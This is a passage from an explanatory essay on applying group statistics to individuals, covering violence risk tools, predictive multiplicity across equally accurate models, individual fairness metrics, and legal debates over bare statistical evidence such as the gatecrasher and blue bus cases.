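Courts face this difficulty whenever an expert who has studied groups testifies about one person. The American scholars David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin named it the "group to individual" (G2i) problem. It has been especially controversial with tools that estimate whether an offender will be violent again.

One such tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. Of the 618 people in its data, 192 committed further violence, including 41 of the 116 (35%) in the fifth category. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95% *confidence interval* of 27% to 44% for this category's rate. The method used to build such an interval captures the true rate in 95% of samples. They then calculated an interval of 3% to 91% for a single person in the category. They judged that margins of this size made the results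 for individuals "virtually meaningless".

Both intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here θ̂ is the proportion who reoffended, *n* is the number of people observed, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With θ̂ = 0.35 and *n* = 116, the formula gives 27% to 44%. For the individual interval, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept θ̂ at 0.35 and set *n* to 1.

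Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that this calculation has no meaning. It assumes a reoffending rate of 35% in a sample of one person, which could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. The formula is also unreliable for so small a sample. If the true risk were 20%, the supposed 95% interval would contain it only 80% of the time. More fundamentally, the formula still estimates the rate for the category, however small *n* is.

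Imrey and Dawid then argue that no formula could do better with these data. They imagine two populations. In one, every offender has a 60% risk of further violence. In the other, 60% of offenders are certain to be violent again and the remaining 40% never will be. If two people are drawn at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both will be violent again, a 48% chance that only one will and a 16% chance that neither will. Even larger samples cannot distinguish the two populations as long as each person supplies only one outcome.

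Repeated observations would distinguish the two populations. If researchers observed each of ten people five times, each member of the divided population would show the same result every time, while most members of the uniform population would show a mixture. Doctors can do this for migraines or epileptic seizures. The agency could similarly check Nora's award for each of the past 24 months and get a frequency from her own history, but it would still have to assume that this month resembles the others.

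Imrey and Dawid are right about the calculation, but their reply does not give the offender a risk of his own. It removes a very wide interval without providing another. In their terms, these tools produce an *individualized* risk, the rate in a group that shares the person's recorded characteristics. They warn that a phrase like "her risk" is misleading, because the number comes from other people's histories. More data can make that number more precise. By pooling information across the nine categories, they narrow the interval for the fifth from 27–44% to 27–35%. But even an exact rate would not settle what one offender will do.

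They also point out that a tool can reduce violence overall without anyone knowing individual risks, if it separates high-rate groups from low-rate ones. This is a good argument that the tool is useful, but the benefit is to the population, as with the agency's screening.

### When equally good models disagree

The reference class problem has a practical counterpart in machine learning. Developers rarely choose a reference class explicitly when they train a model, but their other choices, such as which features to include, have a similar effect. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is called *predictive multiplicity*.

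Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Four simple models each classify 75 people correctly and misclassify a different group of 25. The models are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Yet any two disagree about 50 people, and whichever model is used, each of the 100 people would receive a different result from at least one of the others.

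The paper defines two measures that compare a baseline model with all competing models whose error rate is at most a chosen amount higher.

- *Ambiguity* is the share of people to whom at least one competing model gives a different result.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of results that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Marx and colleagues measured both for models predicting rearrest, using records of 5,380 American defendants. The best linear model, which adds up points for features such as age and prior offences, was wrong about a third of the time. Among models at most one percentage point less accurate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

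A casual search can miss most of this disagreement. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with standard software instead of searching all linear models, they found an ambiguity of only 10% on the same records. So an agency that tries a few alternative models and finds little disagreement has not shown that little exists.

Ambiguity can also affect some groups more than others. In data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures to risk scores, found a different pattern for rearrest: 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Its results vary considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models count as competitors.

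Models sometimes disagree less. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two random models agreed about a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the released prisoners, but for the other three in ten or so, the result depended on the choice of model. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a score, may have excluded the models that would have disagreed most.

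### Whether the choice of model makes a flag arbitrary

Suppose two companies each offer the benefits agency a screening model. Each model wrongly flags 1,960 honest claimants and finds 1,800 of the 2,000 overpaid ones, so their error rates are identical. Both flag the same 960 honest people, but each also flags another 1,000 whom the other clears, so whether these 2,000 people are flagged depends on which model the agency buys.

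Both models also flag the same 1,700 overpaid people, and each flags 100 more whom the other misses. In total they disagree about only 2,200 people, or 2.2% of claimants. But of the 1,960 honest people each model flags, the other would not have flagged 1,000, or 51%.

Suppose Nora is one of the 1,000 people whom only the purchased model flags. The model would treat the same record the same way every time, so her flag is not arbitrary in the way a coin toss is. The agency can also explain how her features produced the score. But it cannot justify the result by the model's accuracy, because an equally accurate model would have cleared her. Black, Raghavan and Barocas ask in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) why a person should suffer an adverse decision when an equally accurate model would treat her more favourably. If the agency chose the model because it was cheaper, that may be a good reason for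 the purchase, but it does not depend on any fact about Nora.

Human decisions have a similar weakness. Two equally competent officials would disagree about some files, and nobody concludes that every decision by either of them is illegitimate. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman accept that arbitrariness alone does not always make a decision wrong, but they are concerned about scale. One official's quirks affect only the files that official handles, and an applicant whom one employer turns down on a whim can try another. If many employers use the same model, its quirks can lead all of them to reject the same person. A welfare agency is an extreme case, because Nora cannot claim the benefit from anyone else. The same model may also flag her again next month for the same reason.

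The objection is therefore right that the agency's accuracy figures do not explain why she was flagged, but it does not show that the agency was wrong to use a model or that a different model would have been fairer overall.

### Reconciling the models, abstaining and drawing lots

Roth and colleagues reply that two equally accurate models that disagree substantially cannot both be as good as the data allow. Their procedure uses the disagreement to improve them. Suppose that two models' scores differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. One can split these people into those to whom the first model gives the higher score and those to whom the second does. At least one part contains a share α/2 or more. Within it, the two average scores differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the true rate. For that model,

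$$\text{share of population} \times (\text{true rate}-\text{average score})^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{\alpha\epsilon^2}{8}$$

Shifting the model's scores in this part by the size of the gap reduces its average squared error by the quantity on the left. One then compares the models again. Every round removes at least a minimum amount of error, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models agree about almost everyone.

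In the example, the first model alone flags 1,100 people, of whom 1,000 are honest and 100 overpaid. Its average score for them might be 48%, and the other model's 5%. The agency checks a random sample of them and finds that it overpaid about 9%. The first model's scores for this group are far too high, and after the correction it no longer flags them. The same check also clears the 1,100 people whom only the second model flags. Wrong flags fall from 1,960 to 960, but the agency finds 1,700 overpaid people instead of 1,800.

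Marx and colleagues found high ambiguity, which seems to contradict this, but they compared only linear models, and a reconciled model need not be linear. The agency may therefore have to give up a simple scoring formula that it could explain to claimants. It also has to check people in the disputed group, and both sides must accept the same data.

The procedure produces agreement, but not necessarily truth. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with two worlds. In one, each day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. Records of rain cannot distinguish the two worlds, for the same reason that single outcomes could not distinguish Imrey and Dawid's two populations.

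The models will also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who belongs to the last 1%, and concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They reply that such people are few enough for an institution to give them expert attention or the benefit of the doubt. Among 100,000 claimants, though, 1% is 1,000 people, more than a quarter of the number the agency flags. Whether the agency can do this depends on its staff as well as on the percentage.

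A simpler response is to *abstain*, which means not acting on a person's score when good models disagree about that person. Marx and colleagues suggest ignoring the prediction in such cases, or even not using a model at all. The agency would pass the 2,200 disputed claimants to staff without suspending anyone's payment. This would protect Nora if a flag normally triggered a suspension, but if a flag only leads to a review by staff, she would get the same review as before. Abstaining also leaves many scores unused when disagreement is common. With an ambiguity of 44%, a court would have to set aside the score for almost half of all defendants.

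The agency could instead resolve every disagreement in the claimant's favour by flagging only people whom both models flag. In this example, it would miss 100 more overpaid people and spare 1,000 honest ones, the same totals as under reconciliation. Singh and Castillo tested such a policy by giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of their models. Compared with a single model of the same type, the false positive rate fell from 43% to 28%, but the false negative rate rose from 17% to 31%. They defend the policy by the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and describe it as a built-in appeal for people who lack the means to contest a score. The trade-off may be worthwhile, but other people are harmed if a wrongly cleared prisoner commits another crime.

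The agency could randomize by picking one of the two models by lot for each claimant. Each of the 2,000 disputed honest people would then have a 50% chance of a flag, and the expected number of wrong flags would still be 1,960. This partly answers Creel and Hellman's concern, because no one would lose every time merely through the quirks of one model. But it gives Nora a worse explanation, since the agency would have to tell her that a draw decided which model was used for her claim. Singh and Castillo note that people often dislike randomized decisions. Combining the models by a vote avoids the lottery, though they object that voting makes the result harder to interpret.

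All these remedies detect a doubtful flag only when the models disagree, so they do nothing for the 960 honest claimants whom both models flag. If Nora is one of them, she cannot complain that being flagged depended on which model the agency bought, and the agency may take the models' agreement as confirmation. But her payslips would show that the agency had paid her correctly all along.

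## Treating similar people similarly

Nora's complaint that a colleague with similar earnings kept his payment does not depend on whether either of them has a risk of their own. *Individual fairness* requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. It is the main attempt in computer science to turn such complaints into a guarantee for each person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) because a system can treat groups equally and still be blatantly unfair to individuals.

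### The condition and two close claimants

The condition applies to every pair of people *x* and *y*:

$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y)$$

- *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between the two people. It runs from 0, for people who are the same for the purposes of the decision, to 1, for people who are completely different.
- *M* is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability of each outcome. *Mx* might be a 55% chance of a flag and a 45% chance of being cleared.
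- *D* is the distance between two sets of probabilities. When the only outcomes are "flagged" and "cleared", the simplest version of *D* is the difference between the two people's chances of a flag.

Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores above 40%. Nora scores 41%, her colleague scores 39%, and a regulator has set the distance between them at 0.1. The cut-off gives her a 100% chance of being flagged and him a 0% chance, so *D* is 1, ten times the limit. Moving the cut-off would only create the same problem for another pair.

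Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if people's features vary continuously, a yes-or-no rule can meet the condition only by giving everyone the same result. Under such a rule *D* is always 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must get the same result. A chain of such close neighbours connects any two claimants, so everyone along it must get the same result too. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites Johnson and Jordan's related objection that a principle like this would forbid a minimum driving age. Such a limit lets everyone know in advance whether they qualify, so breaking the condition is not always a fault.

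The agency can comply by randomizing. Suppose that every two points of score correspond to a distance of 0.1, and that the chance of a flag rises steadily from 0% at a score of 30% to 100% at a score of 50%. Nora then has a 55% chance of a flag and her colleague a 45% chance, which is exactly the permitted difference. Dwork and colleagues show how to find the best procedure of this kind. The agency assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, and a standard optimization method finds the probabilities that minimize the expected loss while satisfying the condition for every pair.

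This guarantee covers people's chances of being flagged, so their outcomes can still differ. If the agency makes a separate draw for each claimant, there is a 50.5% chance that it will flag only one of the two. It could instead draw a single threshold between 30% and 50% each month and apply it to everyone. The two would then get different results only 10% of the time, but each month's threshold would still be a hard cut-off, and someone just above it could repeat Nora's original complaint.

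### Equal rates, equal treatment and justified treatment

Parity between groups guarantees an individual much less than individual fairness does. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, imagine a society of men and women, half of them blue and half green, in which a system jails all blue men and green women and nobody else. Its false positive rate is equal for men and women, and for blue and green people, but they call this equality "cold comfort" to a blue man. Individual fairness would forbid this system unless the distance between people depended on their combination of sex and colour.

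Individual fairness also gives a person a claim she could prove. Ben-David and colleagues show that two people are enough to establish a violation, and that no later case can undo it. A disparity between groups can't be proved this way, because adding more people to the data can always restore equal rates. Nora would need her record, her colleague's record and the official distance between them. If the agency randomizes its decisions, she would also need both probabilities, since the two outcomes could differ by chance.

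But a system can satisfy the condition without being justified. Fleisher gives the example of a college admissions system that rejects everyone. It treats similar applicants similarly because it treats all applicants the same, yet those who could have succeeded at college have a good complaint. The benefits agency could likewise comply by suspending all 100,000 payments. It could also comply by flagging 3,760 claimants at random, but it would then find about 75 of the overpaid people instead of 1,800.

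An agency can even correct a violation by making someone worse off. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people in which only one receives a favourable decision. Withdrawing that decision would treat them all alike with the fewest changes, but it would help nobody. The agency could therefore answer Nora by suspending her colleague's payment.

A defender might say that rejecting everyone is unjust or wasteful without being *unfair*. Fleisher replies that a rejected applicant could aptly call it unfair, and that a definition of fairness which permits such decisions does little to help make systems more ethical. The first reply depends on how people use the word "unfair", but the second is convincing. Nora wants her payment to depend on whether her award was correct, and comparing her with her colleague can't show whether it was.

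### Who decides what counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues assume that the distance *d* is already available, and they admit that justifying this assumption is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

Fleisher argues that the moral judgement lies in the choice of *d*. He compares two universities. The first uses a system that favours white applicants, because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can satisfy the condition with a suitable *d*, so satisfying it does not show which of them is acting fairly.

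Nora's case has the same difficulty. Suppose an honest person's chance of a flag is 11% with irregular earnings and 1% with regular earnings, as in the earlier table. If irregular earnings alone put two people 0.2 apart, the ten-point difference is acceptable. If the regulator decides that irregular earnings should hardly count and sets the distance at 0.01, the same system seriously violates the requirement. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that the measure can be manipulated in score-based systems, and argues that some choices of features and distance make it very weak. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity an "essentially contested construct", one that people understand in several competing ways, and criticises research on individual fairness for playing this down.

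A defender can accept that the moral judgements come first and still use the distance to collect them in one place and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, though he thinks it makes individual fairness one tool among several rather than the definition of fairness. If an agency had to publish how much weight it gives irregular earnings, Nora would have a specific claim to dispute.

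Fleisher's most radical objection is that for some decisions no such distance exists. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and a test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee reasonably still cannot choose. If being undecided means that both applicants are equally far from an ideal applicant, then Claire was as far away as Bridget both before and after the retake. But the better score must have brought her closer, so no measure of distance can match the committee's judgments.

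The argument works only if the committee's indecision means the distances are exactly equal. The committee could say instead that the distances differ by too little to matter, but it would then be inventing a precision its values lack. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking, which would place weaker limits on treatment. The problem is less serious for a benefits agency, which mainly asks whether an award was correct, than for a college weighing community service against scientific talent.

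In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that individual fairness and fairness between groups can rest on the same principles, and that the conflict people often see between them comes from unstated assumptions about the particular case. Binns imagines an employer who adjusts a model because it favours men. A man who loses an interview as a result complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. But if women had fewer chances to gain qualifications, they may be more able than men with the same qualifications. Dwork and colleagues suggest that one could adjust the distance to reflect such disadvantages, and the man and the women might then no longer count as similar.

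Binns also observes that an individually fair model still generalizes about everyone who shares the same features, which makes individual fairness a special case of group fairness. If the agency measures distance only on the features its model uses, an honest claimant and an overpaid one with identical records are at distance 0, so the condition requires the agency to give them the same chance of being flagged. To tell them apart, the agency would have to look at something outside those records, such as Nora's payslips.

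### Learning the distance from human judgements

The lack of an agreed distance has kept individual fairness from wide use, and researchers have tried to learn one by asking people. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, rely on questions of the form "is person *i* more similar to *j* or to *k*?", which experts often find easier than putting a number on similarity. They assume that experts make mistakes, and that mistakes are more common when the two distances are close:

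$$P(\text{expert chooses } k) = \frac{e^{d^2(i,j)}}{e^{d^2(i,j)} + e^{d^2(i,k)}}$$

If Nora's squared distance is 1 from her colleague and 2 from another claimant, an expert will choose the colleague as more similar to her 73% of the time. The method uses many such answers to estimate the weights that the distance gives to features and pairs of features. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people in the data grows.

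The proof assumes that a true distance exists and that experts' errors are random. Fleisher objects that human judges share biases, which combining their answers does not cancel out. If most experts are suspicious of people with irregular work, asking more experts will only measure that suspicion more precisely.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, provides some evidence of how far people agree about who is similar. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement was 0.55 for the African-American pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Sixty other people then judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. They agreed less, at 0.40 among Black respondents and 0.43 among white respondents. The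 typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the typical white respondent, though Shah does not treat this difference as established. With this much disagreement, a single official measure of similarity would overrule many people's views of who is similar.

Other researchers ask which features should count at all. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers see pairs of defendants who are similar on a chosen set of features but have very different risk scores. If including race in the set changes how often people judge the gaps unfair, that is evidence about whether the distance measure should include race. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) similarly uses lay judgements to study whether a person's effort should count.

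Even with an agreed distance, an agency could meet the condition without changing any decisions. Shah took a model that predicts reoffending and moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 50%, so that scores of 55% and 45% became 50.5% and 49.5%. The share of tested pairs with too large a gap fell from 22% to zero. But every score stayed on the same side of the 50% threshold, so no decision changed. To protect Nora, the condition has to apply to the agency's decision about her as well as to her score.

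### Versions that an agency could guarantee

Even an agency that knew the right distance could test the condition only on past claimants, but it would have to meet it for future ones. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method can guarantee this from a sample. Conditional guarantees face a similar difficulty, because a sample may contain nobody from a very small group that the system treats badly.

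Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, add that perfect fairness can be too hard to compute. They construct a task in which a simple rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly fair, but no efficient learning method that requires perfect fairness can do much better than guessing, because it cannot rule out that each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 for whom the opposite decision is correct. They concede that the distances are contrived, so the result excludes only a method that works for every possible distance measure.

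They therefore allow some failures. For two people drawn at random, with *h* for the probability that the system assigns to each, they require

$$P\big(|h(x)-h(x')| > d(x,x')+\gamma\big) \le \alpha$$

Here γ is a small extra difference in treatment, and α is the share of pairs for which the condition may fail. An agency can check the condition on a large enough sample and expect it to hold approximately for the population. Rothblum and Yona say the condition protects every group that is not too small, but acknowledge that individuals and small groups may still face discrimination.

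The allowance can be more generous than it looks because it is a share of *all* pairs, including pairs of people who have little in common. The 100,000 claimants form about 5 billion pairs, so with α at 1% the condition may fail for 50 million of them. If each claimant has 100 close counterparts, there are only 5 million close pairs. The agency could treat the two people in every close pair differently and still meet the limit. The condition would give Nora some protection only if α were far smaller than the share of all pairs that are close.

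Kearns and colleagues avoid the need for a distance by looking at many decisions about each person. They define a person's error rate as the average chance of a mistake over a range of decision tasks, and require these rates to be nearly equal:

$$P_x\big(|\mathcal{E}(x)-\gamma| > \alpha\big) \le \beta$$

In this formula, ℰ(*x*) is the person's own error rate, γ is now a common rate, α is the permitted deviation from it, and β is the share of people who may fall outside that limit. A version for false positives works the same way.

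If the agency screened everyone monthly for 50 months at the rates in the earlier table, an honest person with irregular earnings would be wrongly flagged 5.5 times on average, and an honest person with regular earnings 0.5 times. If the agency equalized everyone's rate at 2%, each would be wrongly flagged once on average. This would help Nora, who would no longer bear far more than her share of the agency's mistakes.

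But the requirement limits only differences between error rates, so a system that decides every case by tossing a coin also satisfies it, because everyone's error rate is 50%. With β at 1%, as many as 1,000 claimants could have any error rate, and Nora might be one of them. If she is within the limit, she knows roughly how often the agency will wrongly flag her over the years, but she has no evidence about whether this month's flag is a mistake.

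## Why courts hesitate to convict on statistics alone

Suppose the benefits agency sues a flagged claimant with regular earnings to recover an overpayment. It has overpaid 65% of such claimants, and a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. Yet the agency might well lose if that percentage were its only evidence. Evidence that shows only how common a property is in a group to which the person belongs is called *naked* or *bare statistical evidence*. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about why it seems too little for a verdict, even when it makes the verdict very likely to be correct.

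Courts' reluctance to convict on statistics alone is puzzling because *standards of proof*, which set how much proof a decision needs, look like probabilities. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* gives the usual figures as more than 50% for most civil claims and about 90–95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. American police need only "reasonable suspicion" to stop and search someone briefly, which commentators put at 10–50%. *Legal probabilism* uses probability theory to analyse evidence and trials, and many of its supporters hold that proof is a high enough probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes legal probabilism as a minority view among legal scholars.

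### Three cases and their eyewitnesses

Three cases dominate the debate.

- **The gatecrasher** (Jonathan Cohen, 1977). A rodeo has 1,000 people in its seats, but only 499 paid. It issued no tickets, so nobody can prove they paid. The chance that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1%.
- **The prison yard** (Charles Nesson, 1979). A distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill a guard, and then he mixes with them again. The chance that any given prisoner took part is 96%.
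- **The blue bus** (Laurence Tribe, 1971). A bus that nobody can identify hits someone, and one company runs 80% of the buses in the city.

The blue bus example resembles a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the trial judge would not let the jury decide and the highest court in Massachusetts agreed. Krauss recounts in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that the court wanted an "actual belief" in liability, which a probability alone could not supply.

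Each case has a counterpart in which weaker evidence seems good enough. In Gardiner's version of the bus case, a taxi hits a woman called Jeanette in a town where 75% of taxis are red, and that figure alone seems too little for her to win against the red company. If instead half the taxis are red and half green, but Jeanette says the taxi was red and tests show that she gets the colour right 70% of the time, courts are much more likely to find for her, although the chance of a mistake has risen from 25% to 30%. The prison yard case changes in the same way if a guard who is right nine times in ten says he saw this prisoner strike the victim. In the gatecrasher case, if only 10 of 80 spectators paid, there is an 87.5% chance that any given spectator did not. A steward who is right 70% of the time and says he saw the man climb the fence would still be more persuasive.

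Experiments have found the same reluctance outside universities and courts. Psychologists call it the *Wells effect*, after Gary Wells, who described it in 1992. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* (Adams, 2023) reports that large majorities of hypothetical jurors would not find against a company on this kind of evidence. People resist even when they think the evidence is strong enough to support believing that the defendant did it, so they are not simply misreading the numbers.

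Part of the discomfort may come from what would happen if everyone were sued. If the figures justify a judgment against one spectator, they justify one against all 1,000, which is the wholesale result Kotsoglou objects to. At $1 a ticket, the rodeo could collect $1,000 when gatecrashers owe it $501. Krauss suggests that courts could make each spectator pay about 50 cents instead. The total would then be right, but the 499 people who had bought tickets would have to pay again. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because, as Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, relying on statistics in the blue bus case does not guarantee a mistake or put a crowd of people at risk.

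### A causal link to the fact

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that evidence is individualized if it has an appropriate causal connection to the disputed fact. The fact may have caused the evidence, as when a taxi looks red to a witness because it is red. The evidence may have caused the fact, as when a gambling debt leads to a theft. Or both may have a common cause, such as a rage that led someone to insult a police officer and later attack a pedestrian. The blue company's share of the buses has no such connection to the accident. Thomson thought that a causal connection provides a kind of guarantee, without which a correct verdict would be luck.

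In Michael Blome-Tillmann's counterexample, a man walking past the venue sees people streaming through an open gate and decides to join them. The large number of gatecrashers helped to cause his offence, so the statistic is causally linked to it, but the statistic still seems too weak to convict him. A defender of the account can reply that the crowd caused the offence by giving him an opportunity, whereas the statistic supports his guilt only by showing that most spectators had not paid. Gardiner accepts that this reply may preserve the account's central idea.

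Innocent defendants pose a harder problem for Thomson's account. If a witness mistakenly identifies an innocent man, his guilt did not cause her testimony, so on a strict reading her testimony is not individualized evidence. A court would then have to know whether the defendant was guilty before it could tell whether the testimony against him was individualized.

### Sensitivity and the incentive to obey the law

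In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference in terms of *sensitivity*. Someone's belief is sensitive if they would probably not have held it if it were false. If the taxi had been green, Jeanette would probably have said so. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the blue company would still run 80% of the buses, so a court relying on that share would still blame it.

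Enoch and his co-authors argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. Suppose a spectator knows that a court will find against everyone in the seats. Buying a ticket will not protect him, so he may as well climb the fence. If the court instead requires evidence that depends on what he did, he has a reason to buy a ticket.

Gardiner replies that even this spectator can avoid liability by staying away. More importantly, the argument works only when the offence will occur, and the authorities will investigate, whatever this person does. That may be true of littering or minor tax fraud. But if a man refrains from assaulting his neighbour, there will usually be no assault and no case. Enoch and Fisher accept that courts should be able to use statistics in such cases, and give spousal abuse as an example. Gardiner answers that most crimes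 are like this, so their argument would allow statistics almost everywhere. She also thinks it gives the wrong kind of reason for excluding statistics. A person convicted on a statistic seems to have a complaint of their own, which does not depend on how the verdict affects other people's behaviour. This objection is more damaging because it would stand even if the incentives worked perfectly.

Sensitivity could still matter without the incentive argument, but it has counterexamples too. Gardiner imagines a child with two possible fathers. A laboratory contaminates both men's DNA samples and can say only that one of them, Tom, is 90% likely to be the father. If he is the father, the result is sensitive, because it would probably have been different if he were not. Yet Gardiner thinks the result should not be enough to establish paternity, even though courts often treat the standard as 65–75%.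 Not everyone will share this intuition, since a damaged test that is right 90% of the time seems much like an equally reliable witness.

A false belief can never be sensitive, so the account also implies that no mistaken conviction met the standard of proof. But a court that carefully weighed misleading evidence may have done nothing wrong. Enoch and his co-authors reply that sensitivity is a mark of good individualized evidence, and that even good statistical evidence lacks it. This is plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence in a particular case is good enough.

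### Errors that call for an explanation

Martin Smith's account avoids the problem of innocent defendants. Evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If Jeanette says the taxi was red but it was actually green, something must have gone wrong, such as the light being bad or Jeanette lying. If the unidentified bus belonged to the smaller company, nothing needs explaining, because that company runs a fifth of the buses. Smith would allow a verdict of guilt or liability only where the evidence gives it normic support. An innocent person can still lose under this standard, but only if something abnormal has happened.

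Enoch and his co-authors ask why the law should care about this, since a mistake does the same harm whether or not it calls for an explanation. Gardiner answers that a court wrongs someone it has mistakenly convicted if all it can say to them is "you win some, you lose some". She also argues that, on this standard, stopping and searching people purely because of their demographic group would imply that members of the group normally commit the crime, which insults them.

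Whether an error calls for an explanation may depend on who is asking. Ross notes that a psychologist who knows how often witnesses fail under stress might find one more failure unremarkable. As knowledge of human memory improves, testimony could lose its normic support and become as "statistical" as evidence about bus ownership. Smith could say that each mistake still has a cause, such as poor light. But the presence of a particular bus on a particular road also has a cause, and Smith would need to explain why only one of these counts.

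Ross also combines several statistics. Suppose the blue company runs 75% of the buses and the red company 25%. The bus left tyre marks that match 90% of blue buses and 5% of red ones, and a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones. If tyres and hubcaps vary independently within each company, the odds that the bus was blue are

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}\times\frac{0.96}{0.02} = 3\times 18\times 48 = 2{,}592 \text{ to } 1$$

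That is a probability of 99.96%. A red bus with these tyres and this hubcap would be rare but need no special explanation, so Smith's standard seems to rule out a verdict that most people would accept. Thomson's account handles this case better, because the bus itself left the marks and the hubcap.

### Knowledge and relevant alternatives

Some philosophers say that a court must know that the defendant is guilty before it convicts. Many people think you can't know from the odds alone that your lottery ticket has lost, though you can know it from reading the results in a newspaper that occasionally makes misprints. Requiring knowledge seems too strict for civil cases, where a court can find against someone while quite unsure that they are liable. Sarah Moss responds that people can know probabilities as well as facts. On her view, a criminal court must know that guilt is beyond reasonable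 doubt, and a civil court must know that the defendant is *probably* liable. She argues that statistics alone do not provide this knowledge.

Ross objects to knowledge accounts in general because nobody can know something false, so every wrongful conviction would breach the standard, however careful the court was. Moss's version may partly avoid this problem, because someone could know that a defendant is probably liable even if it turns out that he isn't. Blome-Tillmann instead requires only that the court be likely enough to have knowledge. Krauss makes a more basic objection, that Moss gives no good argument that defendants have a right to be judged on knowledge. He found no such requirement in a sample of American model instructions to civil juries, under which jurors decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Moss could reply that instructions describe the law rather than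 justify it, but she would then need a moral argument for the right.

On Gardiner's *relevant alternatives* account, evidence that proves a claim must rule out the relevant ways the claim could be false, but it need not rule out far-fetched ones. In the prison yard case, an obvious alternative is that the defendant is the prisoner who hid, and the statistic does not rule this out for him in particular. If a good witness identifies him, the remaining alternatives, such as an unknown twin, may be remote enough to ignore.

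This explains the cases well if we already know which alternatives are relevant. If relevance depended only on probability, a 4% chance of innocence in the prison yard would matter less than a 10% chance that a witness is wrong. Adams reports Gardiner's view that a jury can set aside possibilities that violate its expectations of social life, and that these expectations vary between domains. That gives juries some guidance, but someone who thinks it is normal for witnesses to make mistakes will set aside different possibilities.

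### How detailed the accusation must be

Di Bello argues in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough* that statistical evidence lacks the detail needed to convict. A prosecutor has to tell a story about what the defendant did, and the evidence must support a story as detailed as the charge requires. In his version of the prison yard example, 99 of 100 factory workers kill a guard. It is therefore 99% likely that a given worker took part "by doing something or other", but not that he committed any specific act, such as holding the guard down or throwing a punch.

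Non-statistical evidence can also fail this test. A witness who saw the defendant running along Fifth Avenue on the day of a robbery, for example, has not described a robbery. Statistical evidence can sometimes pass the test. If patients die unusually often during one nurse's shifts and nothing else explains it, the figures can't show that she killed any particular patient, but they could support a charge that she exposed patients to a higher risk of death, because that charge is about a pattern.

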